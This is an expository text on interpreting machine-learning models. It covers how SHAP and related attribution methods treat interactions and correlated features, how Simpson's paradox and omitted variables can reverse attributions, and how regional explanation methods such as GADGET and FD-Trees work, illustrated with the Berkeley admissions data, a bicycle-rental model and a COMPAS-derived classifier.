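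The table shows how the games' scores for $x_1$ differ in the product model, using squared error for the loss. In one version of the risk game, the outcome equals the product, and in the other it is an unrelated coin toss, +1 or −1.

| Game | Pure effect | Partial effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0 | +0.5 or −0.5 | +1 or −1 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Risk, outcome equals the product | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
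| Risk, outcome is a coin toss | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the outcome is a coin toss, predicting zero for everyone would be better than using the model's predictions. The sensitivity score is still positive because the predictions vary with $x_1$, but the risk score is negative because that variation makes the predictions worse.

The partial effect in the sensitivity game is 0.5, whereas Laberge and colleagues' squared SHAP score was 0.25. Both methods split the interaction equally between the two features, but the sensitivity game halves the interaction's variance, which is 1, while the squared SHAP score halves the interaction itself and then squares it. Summed over both features, the sensitivity game accounts for all of the variance and the squared SHAP score for only half. A global score therefore depends on whether one divides the interaction before or after summarising the population, even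 if the rule for sharing it is the same.

In the local game, the treatment of interactions can change the sign of a score. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that rates film reviews. The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive because its positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" outweighed its negative main effect.

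Pure and full effects also differed greatly in a global score. In a model of Californian house prices, median income had almost no pure effect in the sensitivity game but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. Someone who looked only at pure effects might have dropped a feature that the model used heavily.

### Additive models and correlated features

In an additive model, every interaction term of the marginal decomposition is zero, so the weights given to these terms make no difference. For the bank's linear model, all three of Laberge and colleagues' formulas give the SHAP values as local scores, and all three give the same global scores.

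Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP values exactly recover the terms of an additive model, even when the terms are nonlinear and the features depend strongly on each other.

Additivity also links local and global attributions more closely, because a person's local score for a feature depends only on their value of that feature. One curve per feature therefore contains everyone's scores. Applicant A's +15 and applicant B's −1 for income are two points on the same curve. The local and global rankings can still differ, as they do for B, because people are at different points on the curves.

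Conditional methods can disagree even about a linear model. Suppose the score is income plus savings, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.5. An applicant has average savings and an income one standard deviation above the mean. The applicant's score is therefore 1, and the average score is 0.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
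| Marginal: pure, partial and full | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional: pure | 1.5 | 0 |
| Conditional: partial (SHAP) | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Conditional: full | 1 | −0.5 |

Someone who knows only this applicant's income would expect savings half a standard deviation above the mean, so the expected score is 1.5. Learning that the savings are average lowers it to 1. The conditional decomposition therefore contains an interaction of −0.5, although the model only adds the two features. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula for this interaction. Correlation can also reverse the sign of a feature's apparent effect.

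*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes the marginal decomposition as minimal, meaning that it contains only interactions the model needs. The conditional decomposition is not minimal because it includes relationships in the data. The marginal version is therefore the better choice for finding interactions in the model.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, argue that explanations disagree only because they treat interactions or the distribution of the data differently. This follows partly from their definition of disagreement, which compares explanations at the same level and counts only differences that come from these two choices. They don't count a difference between a local and a global score as disagreement, because the two describe different aspects of the model. The framework they adopt from Fumagalli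 and colleagues also covers LIME only partly.

### The number of terms

Each possible group of features has its own term, so a model with *d* features can have 2^*d* terms. With three features there are 8, and with 20 there are 1,048,576. Even without groups larger than pairs, 20 features have 20 main effects and 190 interactions. An analyst would struggle to read a list that long once, and nobody could read one for every applicant.

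Many terms may be zero, because a decision tree that uses three features can produce interactions only among those three. Hiabu and colleagues use this fact to make exact calculations possible for models that add up many small trees. If one tree uses two features and another uses three others, calculating all five together takes 31 averages, while treating the trees separately takes 3 + 7 = 10. Their software does this for two kinds of tree-based model, but the number of terms still grows exponentially with the size of the largest interaction.

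Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained on census data relied on interactions between many features at once, so a short list of main effects and pairwise interactions would have left out part of what the model did.

Summaries avoid the long list, but some take more computation than others. Pure and full effects take the least. A feature's pure or full effect needs the values of only two groups of features, whereas its exact Shapley value needs the values of all 2^*d* groups. An analyst can quickly check for interactions by comparing a feature's pure and full effects, without calculating any SHAP values.

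### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) brought the issue to wide attention in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They then compared six local methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted the risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. In 86 per cent of responses to an online study, participants either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

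Interactions cannot explain all of these conflicts. One of the six methods uses the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature, and another multiplies that slope by the feature's value. For applicant B in the bank's linear model, the slopes are 0.5 for income, −8 for missed payments and 1 for years in the job. Multiplying these by B's values gives 29, −32 and 7. Income moves from last place to a close second, although the model has no interactions.

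This also explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues observed. Plain slopes agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of the input. Slopes multiplied by feature values agreed with Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along the path from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. In a linear model with a reference input of zero, the first pair gives each feature's coefficient and the second gives the coefficient times the feature's value.

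More recent work has separated some of these causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many conflicts to different value functions or reference points, and argues that it usually makes little sense to ask which explanation is correct before choosing the properties an explanation should have. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) varied the model instead of the method. Models with the same predictions had substantially different SHAP rankings in about 35 per cent of comparisons, which the paper links to interactions.

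*XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two SHAP algorithms and found that they sometimes disagreed about the direction or size of a feature's contribution. It lists interactions among the possible causes and treats agreement as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique. Agreement between the two SHAP algorithms is weaker evidence, because both calculate Shapley values and would both give a misleading zero when a main effect cancels an interaction.

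## When subgroup and population patterns point in opposite directions

A pattern can hold in every subgroup of a dataset and be the opposite in the whole population. Some attribution methods can produce such reversals too. These reversals are harder to understand than a feature affecting people differently, which interactions explain.

The usual example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44 per cent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 per cent of 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. But individual departments made the decisions, and *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the six largest departments.

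| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but men had a much higher rate overall. About half of the men applied to departments A or B, compared with only 7 per cent of the women, and those two departments admitted 64 per cent of their applicants.

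### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call a complete reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. Let *E* be an outcome such as recovery, *C* a possible cause such as taking a drug, and *F* a property that divides the population in two, such as being female. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, which *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) quotes, requires three inequalities:

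$$P(E\mid C)>P(E\mid \neg C),$$
$$P(E\mid C,F)<P(E\mid \neg C,F),\qquad P(E\mid C,\neg F)<P(E\mid \neg C,\neg F).$$

The drug then seems to help people in general but to harm both women and men. With more than two subgroups, the inequality must reverse in every one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) also includes cases where the difference disappears at one of the levels. In Simpson's own numbers, half of the patients recovered whether or not they were treated, but treated patients recovered more often among both men (61 per cent against 57) and women (44 against 40).

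The Berkeley table meets the strict definition only if departments C and E, where women were behind, are left out. Women were ahead in each of the other four departments, which together admitted 47 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (Vellaisamy, 2014) uses a much smaller table that also meets the definition. History admits 1 of 5 men and 2 of 8 women, geography admits 6 of 8 men and 4 of 5 women, and the totals are 7 of 13 men and 6 of 13 women. The paper also repeats the common story that Berkeley was sued for discrimination. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the judgment and concludes that there was no such case.

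Each sex's overall admission rate is an average of its departmental rates:

$$P(\text{admitted}\mid\text{men})=\sum_d P(\text{admitted}\mid\text{men},d)\,P(d\mid\text{men}).$$

The weights $P(d\mid\text{men})$ are the shares of men who applied to each department. Women's overall rate has different weights, which makes a reversal possible. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* instead weights both sexes' departmental rates by each department's total number of applicants, which gives overall rates of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Vellaisamy credits the statistician Colin Blyth with the general point that an inequality holding in every subgroup also holds overall if the subgroups have the same weights on both sides of the comparison.

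The Berkeley figures could also lead to a different mistake, the ecological fallacy, which is to infer something about individuals from figures about their groups. Departments A and B admitted 64 per cent of applicants, and 9 per cent of their applicants were women. The other four departments admitted 26 per cent of applicants, and 57 per cent of their applicants were women. These totals do not show how men and women fared within any department, so it would be wrong to conclude from them alone that a woman had a worse chance than a man who applied to the same department.

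The ecological fallacy is an error in reasoning, while Simpson's paradox is a relationship between figures that may all be correct. People can commit the fallacy even when there is no reversal between the subgroup and population patterns, as with capital gain in the census model.

### Reversal and masking

Suppose another thousand dollars of savings raises a lender's score by 2 points for 80 per cent of applicants and lowers it by 3 points for the other 20 per cent. The average effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1. If the lender advised everyone to save more, a fifth of applicants would get bad advice. The average hides the minority's effect, but this isn't Simpson's paradox, in which the aggregate reverses a pattern that all subgroups share, because the majority's effect has the same sign as the average.

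The literature often uses the name "Simpson's paradox" for masking anyway. In a US survey of medical spending, 37 per cent of men and 45 per cent of other respondents often felt nervous. Among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had recommended exercise, the figures were 47 and 43 per cent, and *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) presents this subgroup as a case of Simpson's paradox. A single contrary subgroup is much weaker evidence than a reversal in every subgroup, because an analyst who searches enough small subgroups will find some that differ from the population by chance.

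*De-paradox Tree* (2026) distinguishes two sources of the paradox: an imbalance between groups, as at Berkeley, and a difference in effects, where some subgroups agree with the overall trend and others oppose it. But different effects alone produce only masking. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a theorem that a reversal requires the grouping variable to be associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome.

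Masking and reversal require different remedies. With masking, the analyst needs to find the people whom the average misrepresents. With a reversal, the subgroups are already known and agree with one another, and the analyst has to decide which comparison answers the question.

### What cannot reverse

Suppose an analyst has calculated absolute SHAP values for features A and B for every applicant, and then compares the averages. Let $w_k$ be the share of applicants in subgroup *k*, and let $\bar a_k$ and $\bar b_k$ be the two features' average scores there. The difference between the global scores is

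$$\bar a-\bar b=\sum_k w_k\,(\bar a_k-\bar b_k).$$

If feature A has a higher average score than feature B in every subgroup, it also has a higher average score overall. This is because every applicant has a score for both features, so both overall averages use the same subgroup weights. The Berkeley reversal was possible because men and women applied to departments in different proportions, so their overall admission rates weighted the departments differently.

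The proof works for any score that is an average over people, including the mean squared SHAP value and the share of people for whom a feature ranks in the top three. It does not work for medians. Suppose A's scores are 0, 2 and 2 in one group and 0, 8 and 8 in another, while B's are 1, 1 and 9 in the first group and 7, 7 and 7 in the second. A has the higher median in both groups, 2 against 1 and 8 against 7, but B has the higher median when the groups are combined, 7 against 2. Ranges can reverse too, because a feature that varies little within groups may vary a lot between them.

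Partial dependence cannot fall where every ICE curve rises. If $f_i(t)$ is the prediction for person *i* with income set to *t*, the change in partial dependence from *t* to a higher income *u* is

$$\mathrm{PD}(u)-\mathrm{PD}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[f_i(u)-f_i(t)\bigr].$$

Every term on the right is positive, so the left side is too. The average includes the same people at both incomes.

The mean prediction among people who really have a given income lacks this protection. Let *x* be income, let *w* stand for the other features, and let $p(w\mid x)$ be their distribution at that income. The slope of the mean prediction has two parts:

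$$\frac{d}{dx}\mathbb{E}[f\mid x]=\int\frac{\partial f(x,w)}{\partial x}\,p(w\mid x)\,dw+\int f(x,w)\,\frac{\partial p(w\mid x)}{\partial x}\,dw.$$

Vellaisamy gives the same formula for the distribution of an outcome. The first integral averages the individual slopes. The second comes from the change in which individuals are averaged, and if it is negative and large enough, the mean prediction falls even though every individual curve rises. Partial dependence uses one fixed distribution of the other features, so it has no second term.

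Accumulated local effects are an intermediate case. They also rise if every ICE curve rises, because they add up average changes. But they can fall overall even when every subgroup's curve ends higher than it began. Suppose homeowners' predictions rise by 3 points as income goes from low to middle and fall by 2 as it goes from middle to high, while renters' predictions fall by 2 and then rise by 3. Both groups' curves end 1 point higher. If renters make up 90 per cent of the people in the lower interval and homeowners 90 per cent in the upper one, the combined curve falls by 1.5 points in each interval and ends 3 points lower. Partial dependence cannot fall overall in this case, because it keeps each group's weight the same at every income.

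### A new background for each group

The proof for averages assumes that each person's scores stay the same when the analyst moves from the population to a subgroup. The scores change if the analyst recalculates them with a new background dataset.

A hypothetical lender operates in two countries and scores each applicant by adding points for income (A) and points for years in the job (B). A is 6 or 4 in the richer country and −4 or −6 in the poorer one, while B is 2 or −2 in both. The countries have equal numbers of applicants, and all combinations of A and B within each country are equally common.

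| Background data and people explained | Mean absolute SHAP value of A | Mean absolute SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 5 | 2 |
| Richer country only | 1 | 2 |
| Poorer country only | 1 | 2 |

Income ranks first for the whole population but second within each country. Every row uses the same model, which has no interactions, and only the background mean changes. An applicant with 6 points for income is 6 points above the mean for the two countries combined, but only 1 point above the mean for the richer country.

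If the analyst had calculated the SHAP values once and then grouped them by country, income would still have led by 5 to 2 in both countries. Two analysts could therefore report opposite rankings for the same model and subgroups, depending only on whether they calculated the values before or after dividing the data.

This can happen when a feature varies mostly between subgroups. A's variance is 26, with 25 from the difference between the countries and 1 from differences within them. B's variance is 4, all of it within countries. The mean squared SHAP values are therefore 26 for A and 4 for B overall, but 1 for A and 4 for B in each country. Permutation importance also reverses. If the outcome equals the score plus unrelated noise, shuffling A across both countries adds 52 to the expected squared error, and shuffling B adds 8. Shuffling within one country adds 2 for A and 8 for B.

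A's global score of 5 is also outside the range of its subgroup scores, which are both 1. Statisticians call the corresponding result for associations the amalgamation paradox. It can occur without a reversal, so a global score may greatly exaggerate a feature's importance within every group even when the ranking stays the same.

Both rankings in this example are correct. Income is the main reason scores differ across all the lender's applicants, and years in the job are the main reason they differ among applicants in the same country.

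### Conditional SHAP values

With a conditional value function, a feature can appear to lower predictions even though increasing it raises the model's output. Suppose the score is $x_1-3x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is debt. Both are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their means. Their correlation is 0.8, because people who earn more tend to borrow more. If debt stays the same, one more standard deviation of income adds one point to anyone's score.

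Someone who knows only an applicant's income would expect a debt of $0.8x_1$ and therefore a score of $x_1-3(0.8x_1)=-1.4x_1$. Someone who knows only the debt would expect a score of $0.8x_2-3x_2=-2.2x_2$. Income's SHAP value averages what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(-1.4x_1)+\tfrac12\bigl[(x_1-3x_2)-(-2.2x_2)\bigr]=-0.2x_1-0.4x_2.$$

The best-fitting line on a plot of income's SHAP values against income has a slope of −0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.52, even though income's coefficient in the model is +1.

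For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.8, the score is −1.4. The conditional SHAP values are −0.52 for income and −0.88 for debt, while the marginal ones are +1 and −2.4. A rejection letter based on the conditional values would list income as a reason, even though a lower income would have made this applicant's score worse. The conditional value for income is negative because someone with a high income probably has large debts.

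This kind of reversal needs both a strong correlation and a large opposing coefficient. With a correlation of 0.8, the coefficient for debt has to be below −1.7. With a correlation of 0.5, it has to be below −3.5, so the model above would give income's SHAP values an upward slope.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe another way conditional values can mislead. In their invented example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Both breakfast and diabetes raise blood glucose. Carbohydrate intake at that one breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient is diabetic, yet its Shapley values fall as intake rises.

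This is because breakfast can also explain a high glucose reading. Under their formulas, a patient with a glucose reading of 125 and an average carbohydrate intake of 60 has about a 3 per cent chance of having diabetes. With the same reading and an intake of 20, the chance is about 96 per cent. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast is not associated with diabetes in the whole population, but it is negatively associated with diabetes among patients with the same glucose level.

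A good predictive model should use carbohydrates in this way, so the negative attribution describes the prediction correctly. It would be wrong only if read as a claim that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. In the income example, by contrast, the sign is misleading even as a description of the model.

Martin and Haufe propose Shapley values that treat the other features as if set by intervention. Setting a patient's glucose directly would remove its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates would get a score of zero. The method needs a causal diagram, which generally cannot be inferred from the data alone.

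### Models refitted without the grouping variable

A lender may have to leave a grouping variable out of its model because the variable is a protected characteristic or was not recorded. When the model is refitted without it, another feature's effect on the predictions can reverse direction.

Take the lender with two countries again, and suppose that actual repayment, in suitable units, is A − 8 in the richer country and A + 8 in the poorer one. The four possible combinations are:

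| Country | Income points (A) | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Richer | 6 | −2 |
| Richer | 4 | −4 |
| Poorer | −4 | 4 |
| Poorer | −6 | 2 |

Within each country, repayment is one unit higher for each additional income point, so a linear model that includes country gives income a coefficient of +1. If the model omits country, the best-fitting line through all four points has a slope of −0.54. Marginal SHAP values describe both models accurately, so they rise with income for the first model and fall for the second.

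The standard formula for a linear regression that leaves out a variable *W* gives the same result:

$$\tilde\beta_1=\beta_1+\beta_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the coefficients of *X* and *W* in the full model, and $\tilde\beta_1$ is the coefficient of *X* after refitting. If *W* is +1 for the richer country and −1 for the poorer one, $\tilde\beta_1$ is 1 − 8 × 5/26 = −0.54. The −1.4 in the income and debt example is likewise the slope of a model refitted on income alone. Conditional SHAP values partly reflect such refitted models even when the analyst trains only one model.

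Knaeble and Dutter (2015), in *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*, give an exact condition for a change of sign. When the added variable is a single one, *u*, it reverses the coefficient of *x* in a model of *y* if and only if

$$\frac{r_{ux}\,r_{uy}}{r_{xy}}>1,$$

where each *r* is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. For the four combinations in the table, the ratio is about 1.07. No correlation exceeds 1 in size, so *u* must be more strongly correlated with both *x* and *y* than they are with each other. If income and repayment have a correlation of 0.6, for example, no single missing variable with a correlation below 0.6 with either one can reverse the coefficient.

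The Berkeley data can also produce a reversal. A linear model that predicts admission from sex alone has a coefficient of −14.2 percentage points for women. Adding a separate term for each department changes this to +1.9 points. Women were 41 per cent of the applicants to these departments, so the marginal SHAP value of sex changes from −8.4 to +1.1 points for women and from +5.7 to −0.8 points for men.

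Statisticians call an association collapsible over a variable if ignoring the variable doesn't change the association. Whether an association is collapsible depends on how it is measured. Suppose that two groups are the same size and half of the people in each have a guarantor. A guarantor raises the chance of repayment from 50 to 90 per cent in one group and from 10 to 50 per cent in the other. For everyone together, the chance rises from 30 to 70 per cent. The difference is 40 points in each group and overall, so it is collapsible.

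The odds ratio can change when groups are combined, even if the feature is unrelated to group membership. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here, having a guarantor is unrelated to group membership, yet it multiplies the odds of repayment by 9 in each group and by only 5.4 in the combined data. Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, so its coefficient for a guarantor would fall from 2.20 to 1.69 if the lender refitted the model without the group. The sign cannot change in such a case, but a smaller coefficient does not prove that the omitted variable had distorted anything.

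### Which level is right

For claims about the world, the population pattern is sometimes a better guide than the subgroup patterns. Scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a US college admission test, fell between 1992 and 2002 among students in every band of school grades, while the overall average rose from 501 to 516. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this to grade inflation, which moved the best students in each band into the next one up, lowering the average of the band they left. The overall average is therefore the better guide to whether students' scores improved.

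Pearl's answer is that the choice depends on what causes what. In Simpson's medical example, sex influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers, so one should compare treated and untreated patients of the same sex. To get the effect on the whole population, one then averages the results with the same weights for treated and untreated patients:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

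The expression *do*(*X*) means that somebody sets *X*, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. *Z* is the grouping variable, here sex.

The same calculation would be wrong if *Z* were a consequence of *X*. Birth control pills can promote thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. Comparing only women who are pregnant, or only women who are not, would leave out the protective effect. The two situations can produce identical data, so no statistical test can determine whether an analyst should divide the population. Adding more variables may not settle the matter either. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) uses a geometric construction to study cases in which the conclusion reverses with each added variable.

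The Berkeley case is less straightforward than the medical example because an applicant's sex may influence their choice of department. Comparing applicants within departments is the right way to test whether departments favoured men, but it does not measure the total effect of sex on the chance of admission, which includes any effect through the choice of department.

Zhou and colleagues show how an attribution made at the wrong level can mislead. They used a version of Shapley's rule to divide the 14.2-point gap among the six departments. Department A accounted for −6.8 points and B for −6.0, although these were the two departments where women did best compared with men. The scores are negative because A and B admitted many men and few women, which mainly reflects who applied. Zhou and colleagues warn that a reader might mistake these two departments for the most biased.

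Some philosophers reject Pearl's account of why the paradox is surprising. Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that it also occurs with marbles. Red marbles can be more common among the big marbles than the small ones in each of two bags, but less common among the big ones when the bags are combined. People still find this odd, even though no causation is involved. In their survey of university students, only 12 per cent correctly answered that the proportions in the subgroups do not settle the overall comparison. This is a fair objection to a purely causal explanation of the surprise, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which table to use, which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues treat as a separate question.

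Unlike someone studying the world, an analyst explaining a fixed model can change one input and leave the others alone. Pearl proves that an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup also raises it in the population, provided that the action does not change the sizes of the subgroups. Typing a higher income into a model does not change anyone's debt or country, so subgroups defined by debt or country stay the same size and Pearl's result applies. His result is the causal counterpart of the proof that partial dependence cannot fall where every ICE curve rises.

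An analyst can therefore find out whether a model rewards income without a causal theory of lending, but has to keep the model fixed and decide which population to compare people with. Using the answer as advice does require a causal theory. The Berkeley model without departments lowers its prediction for women, and a SHAP value of −8.4 correctly reflects this, but that value would be poor evidence that any department discriminated. The SHAP documentation covers this danger in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which uses a model of customer retention as its example.

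### Evidence from real data

Researchers have found many reversals by searching data for them. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) looked for trends that disappear or reverse within subgroups defined by a second variable. Using eleven features of online answers and the users who wrote them, it confirmed one known paradox and found new ones, including one in a pair of variables that a multivariate logistic regression had missed.

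Such searches can count the same reversal more than once. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that between 20 and 48 per cent of the paradoxes in its real datasets were redundant. If every applicant from one region uses the same branch, for example, dividing the data by region and by branch gives the same reversal twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites simulations in which reversals occurred in at most about 3 per cent of random tables, but cautions that real analysts can divide their data in many ways.

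Evidence about attributions is more limited. Martin and Haufe report associations that vanish or reverse when they replace ordinary Shapley values with their causal version, on several synthetic datasets and one real one. Their comparison is between two scoring rules on the same population. Neither their results nor the searches for reversals in data show a model in practical use that ranked features one way in every subgroup and the opposite way overall. The example with two countries needs only a feature that varies much more between groups than within them, as income often does. An analyst can check for this by calculating the subgroup rankings twice, once with the whole population as background and once with each group's own members.

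## Explanations for regions and subgroups

An analyst can easily check subgroup rankings when the subgroups are known, but often nobody knows which applicants a model treats differently. Regional explanations are an attempt to find out. An algorithm divides the inputs into groups with similar local explanations, and the analyst reports one explanation per group. Some researchers call these cohort explanations.

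*VINE* (Britton, 2019) describes regional explanations as exceptions to a model's general behaviour. If a global explanation of a bicycle-rental model is that warm weather increases rentals, a regional one might add that temperature matters less on weekdays. Discovering this from local explanations alone would be slow. As Britton points out, nobody could realistically debug a model by reading explanations for ten records out of 100,000, because the reader can't tell how far those explanations apply to the rest. Tools that let analysts pick their own groups are useful, but those groups may not be the ones the model treats differently.

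VINE clusters a feature's ICE curves by shape and then searches for a short condition, such as "weekend", that describes each cluster. Herbinger and colleagues warn that clustering first and describing afterwards can produce misleading interpretations, so they define the groups by readable conditions from the start.

### Splitting where the effects differ

Their first method, REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection), works on one feature at a time. It divides the population in two with a condition on some other feature, chosen so that the ICE curves within each half are as similar as possible, and then divides the halves in the same way. Each feature gets its own tree of conditions, so income and savings could end up with different regions. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) is a later version that finds one set of regions for several features:

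1. The analyst chooses which features to explain and which features may define the regions.
2. The algorithm draws an ICE curve for every case and subtracts the curve's own mean, so that only its shape counts.
3. For every possible split, it measures how far the curves in each half lie from that half's average curve, and adds this up over both halves and all the features to explain.
4. It keeps the split with the smallest total and repeats the process in each half, until the regions are too small or another split would bring too little improvement.

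If $h_i(t)$ is the centred curve of case *i* at feature value *t*, and $\bar h_A(t)$ is the average curve in region *A*, the spread for one feature is

$$R(A)=\sum_t\sum_{i\in A}\bigl[h_i(t)-\bar h_A(t)\bigr]^2 .$$

Suppose the lender who scores small loans on income and large loans on savings has 100 applicants, half for each loan size, and the algorithm evaluates income at one point below and one point above its mean. The centred curve runs from −1 to 1 for a small loan and stays at 0 for a large one, so the average runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Every curve is 0.5 away from the average at both values, so the spread is 100 × 2 × 0.25 = 50. Splitting on savings leaves the total at 50 if each half contains equal numbers of small and large loans, while splitting on loan size reduces it to zero.

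Herbinger and colleagues prove that this measure depends only on interactions, so a feature with a large but uniform effect adds nothing to it. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose by 3 for each unit of the first feature when the third feature was positive, and fell by 3 when it was negative. A neural network learned this relationship from 500 cases, but its global partial dependence curve for the first feature was nearly flat. GADGET split the data on the third feature at −0.003, almost exactly at the true boundary of zero, which removed 98.6 per cent of the spread in the first feature's curves.

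The method also works with accumulated local effects, where it compares local slopes, and with SHAP values, where it measures their distance from a fitted curve. The choice of explanation method matters when features are correlated. When the first and third features had a correlation of 0.9, the version based on ICE curves made its first split on the wrong feature in 30 per cent of runs with a neural network, probably because ICE curves include combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur. The version based on accumulated local effects never made this error.

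The SHAP version has a different weakness. SHAP divides an interaction among all the features involved, so interactions between many features add little to the spread. In a test with five regions to find, this version typically stopped at two unless it recalculated the SHAP values after each split, which takes much longer.

GADGET can also split on a feature that has no interactions but is correlated with one that does. Herbinger and colleagues therefore screen the features first with PINT (permutation-based interaction detection). It shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and records how much each feature's local effects vary by chance. After perhaps 100 repetitions, a feature passes if its local effects vary more in the original model than in about 95 per cent of the models trained on shuffled outcomes.

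### Bicycles and defendants

In the bicycle data, each case is an hour in 2011 or 2012, and a random forest predicts the number of rentals from ten features. Only hour of the day and working day passed the screening. GADGET split the data once, into working days and other days, which removed 88 per cent of the spread for these two features. On working days, rentals peak at the rush hours and drop around noon and in the afternoon. On other days the pattern is roughly the opposite, and the global curve for hour doesn't show either pattern properly.

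The screening seems to have been too strict, though. When the researchers also allowed splits on temperature, GADGET divided the working days by temperature, which reduced the spread in the effect of hour by a further 15 per cent and the spread in the effect of temperature by only 3 per cent. A feature can therefore be useful for defining regions even if its own effect varies little between them, but PINT tests only whether that effect varies.

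The second application concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had collected its scores for violent reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues took 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants and trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to predict whether a defendant's score was high or low. It used age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, ethnicity and gender. The results describe this classifier, and the researchers draw no conclusions about COMPAS itself.

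Globally, the predicted risk fell with age. It rose steeply with the number of prior crimes up to about ten and then declined slightly. The type of charge made little difference. On average, the prediction was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and slightly higher for women than for men. The ICE curves behind these averages varied widely, and all five features passed the screening.

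GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then split both age groups by prior crimes. The four regions removed 86 per cent of the spread. Among people with few prior crimes, the predicted risk fell quickly with age and was low for everyone over 32. Among those with more than four, it fell only slowly. The effects of ethnicity and gender also depended on the region:

| | Fewer prior crimes | More prior crimes |
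|---|---|---|
| Younger than about 32 | Larger differences by ethnicity and gender | Slight differences |
| Older than about 32 | Slight differences | Larger differences |

The small global averages hid the two groups in which ethnicity and gender mattered most. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias toward more severe predictions for some defendants.

Another possible explanation for the table is that the model applies the same rule for ethnicity to all four groups. Older defendants with few prior crimes have a low predicted risk and younger defendants with many have a high one, and a given change in the odds changes a low or high probability less than one near 50 per cent. If being African-American multiplied the odds of a high score by 1.65 for everyone, a probability of 5 per cent would rise to 8 per cent, but a probability of 50 per cent would rise to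 62 per cent. The difference would therefore be largest in the middle groups. Repeating the analysis on the logarithm of the odds would help to separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, ethnicity makes a larger difference to the predicted risk of defendants in the middle groups than the global curve suggests.

### Splitting until the model is nearly additive

Laberge and colleagues divide the inputs into regions to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance agree when a model is additive, so functional decomposition trees (FD-Trees) look for regions where the model is nearly additive. One measure of non-additivity is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the sum of the constant and the main effects.

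The toy model has five independent features, each distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The prediction is $x_0$ if $x_1$ is at least zero, and $x_2$ otherwise. Over the whole population, the mean squared difference is 1/6, which is half the variance of the predictions. A split at $x_1=0$ lowers this difference to zero, while a split at $x_0=0$ lowers it only to 5/48 in each half, because both halves still contain both rules. On sampled data, the algorithm split at $x_1=0.02$. The three methods had disagreed strongly about $x_1$ before the split, but gave nearly the same scores within each region.

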